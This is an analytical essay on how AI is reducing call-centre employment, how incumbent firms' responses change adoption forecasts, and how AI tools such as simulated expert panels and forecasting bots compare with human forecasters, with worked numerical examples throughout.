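Gartner (2025) surveyed customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had cut agents because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the figure was 21% in the next survey, in July and August 2026. Organisations that made cuts had lost an average of 16.7% of their agents in 18 months. If they were about the same size as the others, AI had reduced the total number of agents in the surveyed organisations by about 3.5%. Only 7% of leaders had rehired anyone after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to.

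Global call-centre employment has fallen by a similar amount, though over a longer period. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that it is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore a poor explanation. AI could explain the decline, but so could companies moving customers to apps and websites.

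Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with a global decline. If there were still about 17 million agents at the peak, a 5.3% fall would be about 900,000 jobs, far more than the Philippines added. The Philippine count also includes back-office work. AI may be moving some jobs to the Philippines by making offshore agents more useful. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when technology lowers the language barrier.

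In the Straits Times article, the economist JC Punongbayan warns that industry totals do not isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it. He also suggests that the wider Philippine outsourcing industry may mostly have been correcting an unrealistic target when it cut its goal for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million at best. The old target required growth of 9.6% a year, while the new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% the industry achieved in 2025.

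In the field study *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents at an existing company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. The economists measured the assistant's effect by comparing agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, a figure The Straits Times cites. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In the 2023 working paper, the average gain was 14%, and the gain for nov
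ices and low-skilled agents was 34%.

The study is now dated, because its assistant was older than ChatGPT and could only advise a person. It still helps show how much an incumbent can gain without reorganising. If agents handle 15% more issues per hour, a company needs 13% fewer agent hours for the same work. Whether it then employs fewer agents depends on how many queries it gets and what else it asks agents to do, and the study contains no forecast of either.

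### A comparison that moves

Suppose a call-centre company, the incumbent, employs 600 agents and charges $5 per query. A newcomer offers to handle the same queries entirely with AI for $2 each. Switching costs a client another $1 per query, which brings the newcomer's total cost to $3. A forecaster who assumes the incumbent will keep charging $5 concludes that its clients will leave.

If the incumbent buys the same AI, it pays $2 for each query that AI answers and $5 for each that a person answers. If AI answers five sixths of the queries, the average cost is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 5, or $2.50, and the clients stay. The table also shows smaller responses by the incumbent. It assumes that prices equal costs and that every query takes an agent the same amount of time.

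| Incumbent's response | Cost per query | Agents needed | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 600 | Leave |
| AI helps agents to work 15% faster | $4.35 | 522 | Leave |
| AI answers half of the queries | $3.50 | 300 | Leave |
| AI answers two thirds | $3.00 | 200 | Have no reason to prefer either |
| AI answers five sixths | $2.50 | 100 | Stay |

The incumbent can keep its clients only if AI answers more than two thirds of the queries. The forecast that clients would leave turns out to be wrong, but five sixths of the agents' work has gone, and the company has half its former revenue and a sixth of its former staff. An investor asking whether the company would survive would need a different forecast from a union asking about jobs.

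The outcome is sensitive to how much AI cuts the incumbent's costs. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%, according to Revelio Labs. In the example, the incumbent keeps its clients if the cost falls by 50%, to $2.50, but loses them if it falls by only 25%, to $3.75.

The price of AI may also change. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolved query by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost. It expects AI suppliers to stop subsidising their prices and companies to give AI harder problems. If AI cost $3 in the example, an incumbent whose offshore agents handled queries for $2.80 would have no reason to automate. But AI's average cost can rise just because companies give it harder queries. Easy queries might still be cheap to automate, and the incumbent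 would then automate those.

### Four effects of incumbents

Incumbents affect forecasts of how AI spreads because they cut their costs, change what they sell, change the contracts and rules newcomers face, and produce much of the data on adoption. A set of scenarios can account for each of these.

The call-centre operator TP is already cutting costs and aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other measures. Forecasting in rounds is a simple way to account for such responses. The forecaster first estimates what the newcomer will offer, then asks people who know the incumbents how they would respond and how long it would take. In the next round, the forecaster estimates how the newcomer and the clients would react. The forecaster can stop when another round barely changes the forecast.

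How long the incumbent takes to adopt AI matters because clients may leave before it is ready. Suppose the incumbent has a 60% chance of getting its cost below $3 before its contracts expire. The chance that most clients leave is 10% if it succeeds and 80% if it doesn't. The overall chance that most clients leave is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 38%. A forecaster who assumed the incumbent would not respond would have said 80%.

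Incumbents have also begun to change what they sell. TP's website now lists AI products, data services and consulting beside customer service. The Philippine industry has shifted its strategy from adding workers to building AI skills and selling higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Its contact-centre association also credits AI with helping to create new services and kinds of job (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026).

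So far this is mostly a plan. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Philippine export revenue from services is still rising while job growth slows, which is consistent with each worker doing more valuable work. But the industry's own targets are modest. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives a revenue target of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion for 2028. If the industry reached the top of that range with the best-case figure of 2.14 million workers, revenue per worker would be 12% higher than in 2025, and inflation could account for most of that increase.

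A scenario set can include such changes by making the incumbent's response an axis. This axis might have three values: the incumbent uses AI only to help its human agents, automates its existing service, or moves into other services. Combining these with low and high AI capability gives six branches. In the branch where AI is highly capable but incumbents use it only to help agents, the forecaster would have to explain why clients accept this. One possible reason is that newcomers cannot get access to the clients' customer records.

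Contracts can protect an incumbent that has been slow to adopt AI, because an exit fee or a long notice period raises the cost of switching. In the example, switching costs clients $1 per query. If it cost them more than $1.75, an incumbent with a cost of $3.75 would keep them. Incumbents have some control over the cost of switching, so it should vary between branches.

Rules can have a similar effect. In the same January forecasts, Gartner predicted that by 2028, laws giving customers the right to talk to a human would raise the number of queries that human agents handle by 30%. If a third of the customers in the example ask for a person, the newcomer has to hire agents, and its average cost rises from $2 to $3. The $1 cost of switching brings the client's total to $4, so even the incumbent at $3.75 survives.

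Other rules would hurt some incumbents. A bill in the US Congress and proposals from the communications regulator would discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad. Punongbayan thinks clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, and wants researchers to study this separately from automation. A forecaster who saw only the fall in hiring might wrongly attribute it to AI. Forecasters could explore these reactions through a game in which different people play the incumbent, the newcomer, the client and the regulator, much as the AI Futures Project used war games for *AI 2027*.

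Much of the evidence on adoption also comes from incumbents. Klarna counted its own chats, Gartner surveyed managers about their own departments, and the Philippine figures come from trade associations. Managers may find it convenient to attribute job cuts to AI, but Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. New job titles can also look like job cuts. If a company with 600 agents renamed 200 of them "AI supervisors", a database of job titles would show a third of the agents gone when nobody had left.

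To allow for this, the forecaster can write down what incumbents would report in each branch and look for a measure that differs between branches. Hours of paid human work per thousand resolved queries would be a better measure than the number of agents, because it does not depend on job titles or on how many queries arrive. Companies may not want to publish this figure, but the forecaster could survey customers about whether a person resolved their last query.

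### When the firm survives but the work does not

The survival of the incumbent does not settle whether AI has stayed in confined use. The company in the example could end up in any of these positions:

| Outcome | Agents or other staff | Firm survives? | Confined use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests replies, and people answer every query | 522 | Yes | Yes |
| AI answers the easiest half of the queries, which took a fifth of agents' time | 480 | Yes | Yes, if it stops there |
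| AI answers five sixths of all queries | 100 | Yes | No |
| AI answers five sixths, and the firm hires 500 people for healthcare administration | 600 | Yes | No |
| Clients move to the newcomer | 0 | No | No |

The firm survives in four of the five outcomes, but only two of them are confined. In the fourth, total employment is the same as before AI, so an industry association could truthfully report no job losses, but a person who was good at answering routine calls might not qualify for any of the 500 new jobs. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of former call-centre workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

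Most companies still seem to be in one of the first two positions. In Gartner's survey of October 2025, 55% of leaders had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. In the 2026 survey, only 4% had achieved the return they expected from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI ROI falls short for customer service*). Gartner (2026) predicted in March that over half of customer service organisations would double their spending on technology by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. Klarna, where AI took two thirds of the chats and thousands of agents remained, looks most like the second position.

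A forecaster could make the confined branch testable by specifying that in 2030, companies will still pay for at least 70% as many hours of human work per thousand queries as in 2025. The first two outcomes in the table would meet this threshold, at 87% and 80%. The third and fourth would fall below it, both at 17%, as long as the forecaster counts only hours spent on the original kind of query.

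Layoffs would be a bad early indicator for this branch. A survey Gartner (2026) published in April found that 63% of leaders were shrinking their frontline workforce by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made or were planning layoffs. A company with 600 agents that lost 30% of its remaining agents each year and replaced none would have 206 after three years without dismissing anyone. The change would show up first in hiring. A Stanford study from August 2026, described in The Straits Times, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 was lagging in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call this an early indicator and do not claim that AI caused it. Forecasters could track how many agents call centres hire for each one who leaves.

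## Forecasting organisations that use AI to forecast

Forecasting organisations are also incumbents, with their own staff, methods and customers, and they have begun to use AI. When they forecast AI, better AI changes both what they are forecasting and the tool they use to forecast it. An organisation's forecast may therefore differ from last year's because the organisation has learned something about the world or only because it has switched AI models.

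### A review that AI drafted

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text of RAND's review of AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues supplied the outlines, checked the drafts against original sources and sent them back for revision dozens of times between October and December 2025. The errors they corrected included citations of papers that did not exist, misattributed quotations, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than their sources justified.

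They believe AI let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous review in less time, but they did not compare it with a review written without AI. They also saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, which is somewhat reassuring, although reviewers can easily miss an error they share with the models. Faster drafting did not remove other delays. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in February 2026, during peer review, and the team had to add them.

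### Simulated experts and cross-impact balances

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) replaced the experts with one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played every participant in a workshop on Germany's energy transition to 2050.

The workshop used *cross-impact balance analysis*. The consistency check in the British government's first scenarios asked whether two outcomes could occur together. Cross-impact balance analysis asks how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every other, and adds up the influences:

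1. Choose the factors that matter and give each a few possible states.
2. Score the effect of each state on every state of the other factors, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. Pick one state for each factor, which makes a scenario.
4. For each factor, add up the scores that its possible states receive from the rest of the scenario.
5. Keep the scenario if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

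The insurance example from the first section shows how this works. It has three factors: whether AI is reliable, whether the law requires a person to approve claims, and whether insurers use AI widely or narrowly. These are invented scores for the effects on use:

| Influence | On wide use | On narrow use |
|---|---|---|
| AI is reliable | +2 | −2 |
| AI is unreliable | −2 | +2 |
| The law requires a person's approval | −3 | +3 |
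| The law does not require it | +1 | −1 |

Suppose also that wide use scores +1 for repealing the law and −1 for keeping it, while narrow use does the reverse. Wide use scores +1 for reliable AI and −1 for unreliable AI, because it gives developers more data. All other influences are zero.

If AI is reliable and the law stays, wide use scores 2 − 3 = −1 and narrow use scores −2 + 3 = +1, so narrow use is favoured. Narrow use in turn favours keeping the law, so this scenario is consistent. Of the other seven combinations, only unreliable AI with the law and narrow use, and reliable AI with no law and wide use, are also consistent. The three consistent scenarios correspond to Ana and Ben's three branches.

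The confined branch survives because a strong obstacle can outweigh high capability, but it depends heavily on the law's score. If the law's effect were 1 point instead of 3, wide use would outscore narrow use by +1 to −1, and the confined branch would disappear.

The German exercise had 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 such scores and allowed more than 14 million possible scenarios. The model also gave a confidence rating for each score. A program then ran 10,000 simulations, varying the scores more where confidence was low. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, picked one pathway, and a third panel turned it into figures such as a carbon price.

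The simulations tested whether scenarios stayed consistent when the scores changed slightly. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel or with real events, so they have not shown that the scores were good. The chosen pathway reaches net-zero emissions, but this is little evidence of Germany's prospects, because the stakeholder panel had instructions to prefer pathways that do. The method's clearest advantages are that it produces a new set of scenarios in days instead of months and keeps a full transcript, where a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score.

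### Software that looks for different outcomes

Consistent scenarios can still be too similar. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses this with planning software instead of a language model. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The software searches all sequences up to a fixed number of events and returns one story for every distinct outcome it can reach.

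In one case study, it started from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It found eight outcomes, and five of the 15 pairs of countries were at war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had fought by January 2026, and none of the other ten had. Five pairs chosen at random would have had only a 2.2% chance of including all three.

That figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because Abdelwahed and colleagues built the case study after the wars. They also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, although the software's starting data required at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. The software cannot produce an event that the analyst left out.

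The software's default rules create another problem for forecasting AI adoption because they reject any story in which all the main uncertainties end as conventional opinion expects. In the case studies, conventional opinion expected them to end as they began. If the only main uncertainty were whether a hospital reorganises around AI, the software would reject every story in which the hospital used AI for one task and did not reorganise. The analyst can switch this rule off, and should do so when there is a serious possibility that AI use will stay confined.

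### AI against the best human forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people. In its tournaments, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores since 2024:

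| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

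Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and rarely updated their answers. This criticism is fair, but the Metaculus tournaments use current human forecasts and also show almost no gap, so the old baseline is unlikely to be the main reason for the result.

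Copying is a more serious problem. About half of ForecastBench's score depends on questions from prediction platforms, where forecasters see the current market price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. A system could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price, but it would be much less useful where no market exists.

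### From three months to ten years

Forecasters predicting how hospitals or insurers will use AI in 2036 have no such price to copy, and they need different habits. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo". This advice works well for a question that closes in three months, but it can fail badly over ten years.

Suppose an industry has a 2% chance of reorganising around AI in any quarter. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 98% of the time on quarterly questions. Over ten years, the chance of no change is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, so the same prediction is more likely to be wrong than right.

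It is also hard to tell from short questions which forecasters have the right rate. If one forecaster puts the quarterly chance of reorganisation at 1% and another at 2%, they expect about one and two changes in 99 questions, the number that people and bots shared in the spring tournament. Chance could easily hide that difference. Over ten years, though, the first forecaster's rate implies a 33% chance of reorganisation and the second's implies 55%.

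It takes too long to find out whose long-range forecasts are accurate. In 2022, 169 people forecast long-term risks, including those from AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions, on which superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. This applies to people as much as to AI, so the near-term results give no reason to prefer superforecasters or subject experts for a ten-year branch.

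### Ten experts from one model

Asking a model to simulate many experts does not make up for this if their answers all repeat the model's error. Suppose AI will do 40% of claims work in 2036, but a model's forecast is 60%. If it simulates ten experts and every answer is 60%, the average is also 60%, and the forecaster has no more information than one answer would have given.

The usual measure of this is:

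Effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judgements and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. The last column below assumes that each judgement has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points.

| Correlation | Ten judgements are worth | Typical error of their average |
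|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10 points |

Adding more judges hardly helps once the correlation is high. At 0.5, even a thousand judgements are worth slightly less than two.

Ross and Ross told their simulated experts to argue and not agree too quickly. This may bring out considerations that a single answer would leave out, but all five still draw on the same training. The 10,000 simulations do not correct for this, because they vary the scores around values that the same model supplied. If the model underestimates how much a law holds back adoption, most of the simulations will too.

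Using a different model for each expert, which they suggest as an option, should help somewhat. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one dataset. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. That is a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. Those models were judging how sentences relate, so the figure for forecasts could be higher or lower.

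The tournaments suggest that combining forecasts still has some value. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

People share errors too. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey all saw the same historical charts, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies and forecasters belong to the same social networks. It would be useful to give a human panel and several models the same factors to score. If the models all differed from the people in the same direction, the forecaster would know which scores to investigate, but not whether the people or the models were right.

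### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter what it predicts, which Sarma and colleagues discuss as reflexivity. In their account, forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress, and also make regulation seem urgent. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The chip industry began to use it as a planning baseline, and companies invested to keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

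AI could strengthen this effect. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that amplified forecasts may influence decision-makers and markets enough to bring about what they predict. If many investors consulted the same few models, they would also tend to react the same way.

Forecasts that influence their own outcomes are hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that insurers will halve their claims staff, a minister responds with a law to prevent it, and the jobs survive. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The forecaster gets 0.7² = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, even if 70% was the right probability before the minister acted.

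One remedy is to make two conditional forecasts, such as 70% without a law and 20% with one. The second then scores 0.2² = 0.04, but the first, which persuaded the minister, remains untested.

A forecaster could instead publish a single number that allows for the reaction. Suppose the chance of the job losses is 80% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough regulation to lower that chance by half a point. Publishing 80% would lower the chance to 40%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 53%, because 80 − 53/2 is about 53. Forecasts made this way would score well on average, but a minister who read the 53% as the risk of doing nothing would badly underestimate that risk, which is 80%.

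With many similar cases, researchers could directly measure how people react to a forecast. They could forecast job losses for 200 towns, send the forecasts to a random half of the councils and seal the rest. The sealed forecasts would show how accurate the forecaster was, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups would show the effect of receiving a forecast. Nobody can do this for a single event such as the arrival of AGI, but a forecaster can at least record what response the forecast assumes and check whether it happened.

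### A confined branch for forecasting

AI may end up supplying the drafts and probabilities while governments and firms make decisions much as they do now. Good Judgment already works this way, using AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports but always keeping people involved in its work for clients. These uses of AI are point solutions, even if they save a lot of time.

There is much less evidence about decisions than about accuracy. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2024 report that found 37% of UK government departments were actively using AI, but that figure covers every kind of AI use.

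Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. Making forecasts faster or more accurate would not remove that obstacle.

AI might remove the obstacle by making it easy to forecast the results of every option a minister is considering. The minister would still have to trust that the forecasts described causes and not only correlations. Some people also want the limit to stay. Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement and not replace it, which would keep people in charge however accurate the forecasts became.

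A testable version of the confined branch might concern government decisions to spend more than £100 million. In this version, AI drafts most of the forecasts that departments commission in 2030, but fewer than one in ten of these spending decisions comes with a forecast for each option and a stated result that would have changed the choice. This is because the forecasts still do not address the options. If departments began to receive good forecasts for each option and still decided as before, the ceiling would have a different cause. An early sign against the branch would be a department that reran its forecasts every month and had agreed in advance which results would make it revise a policy.
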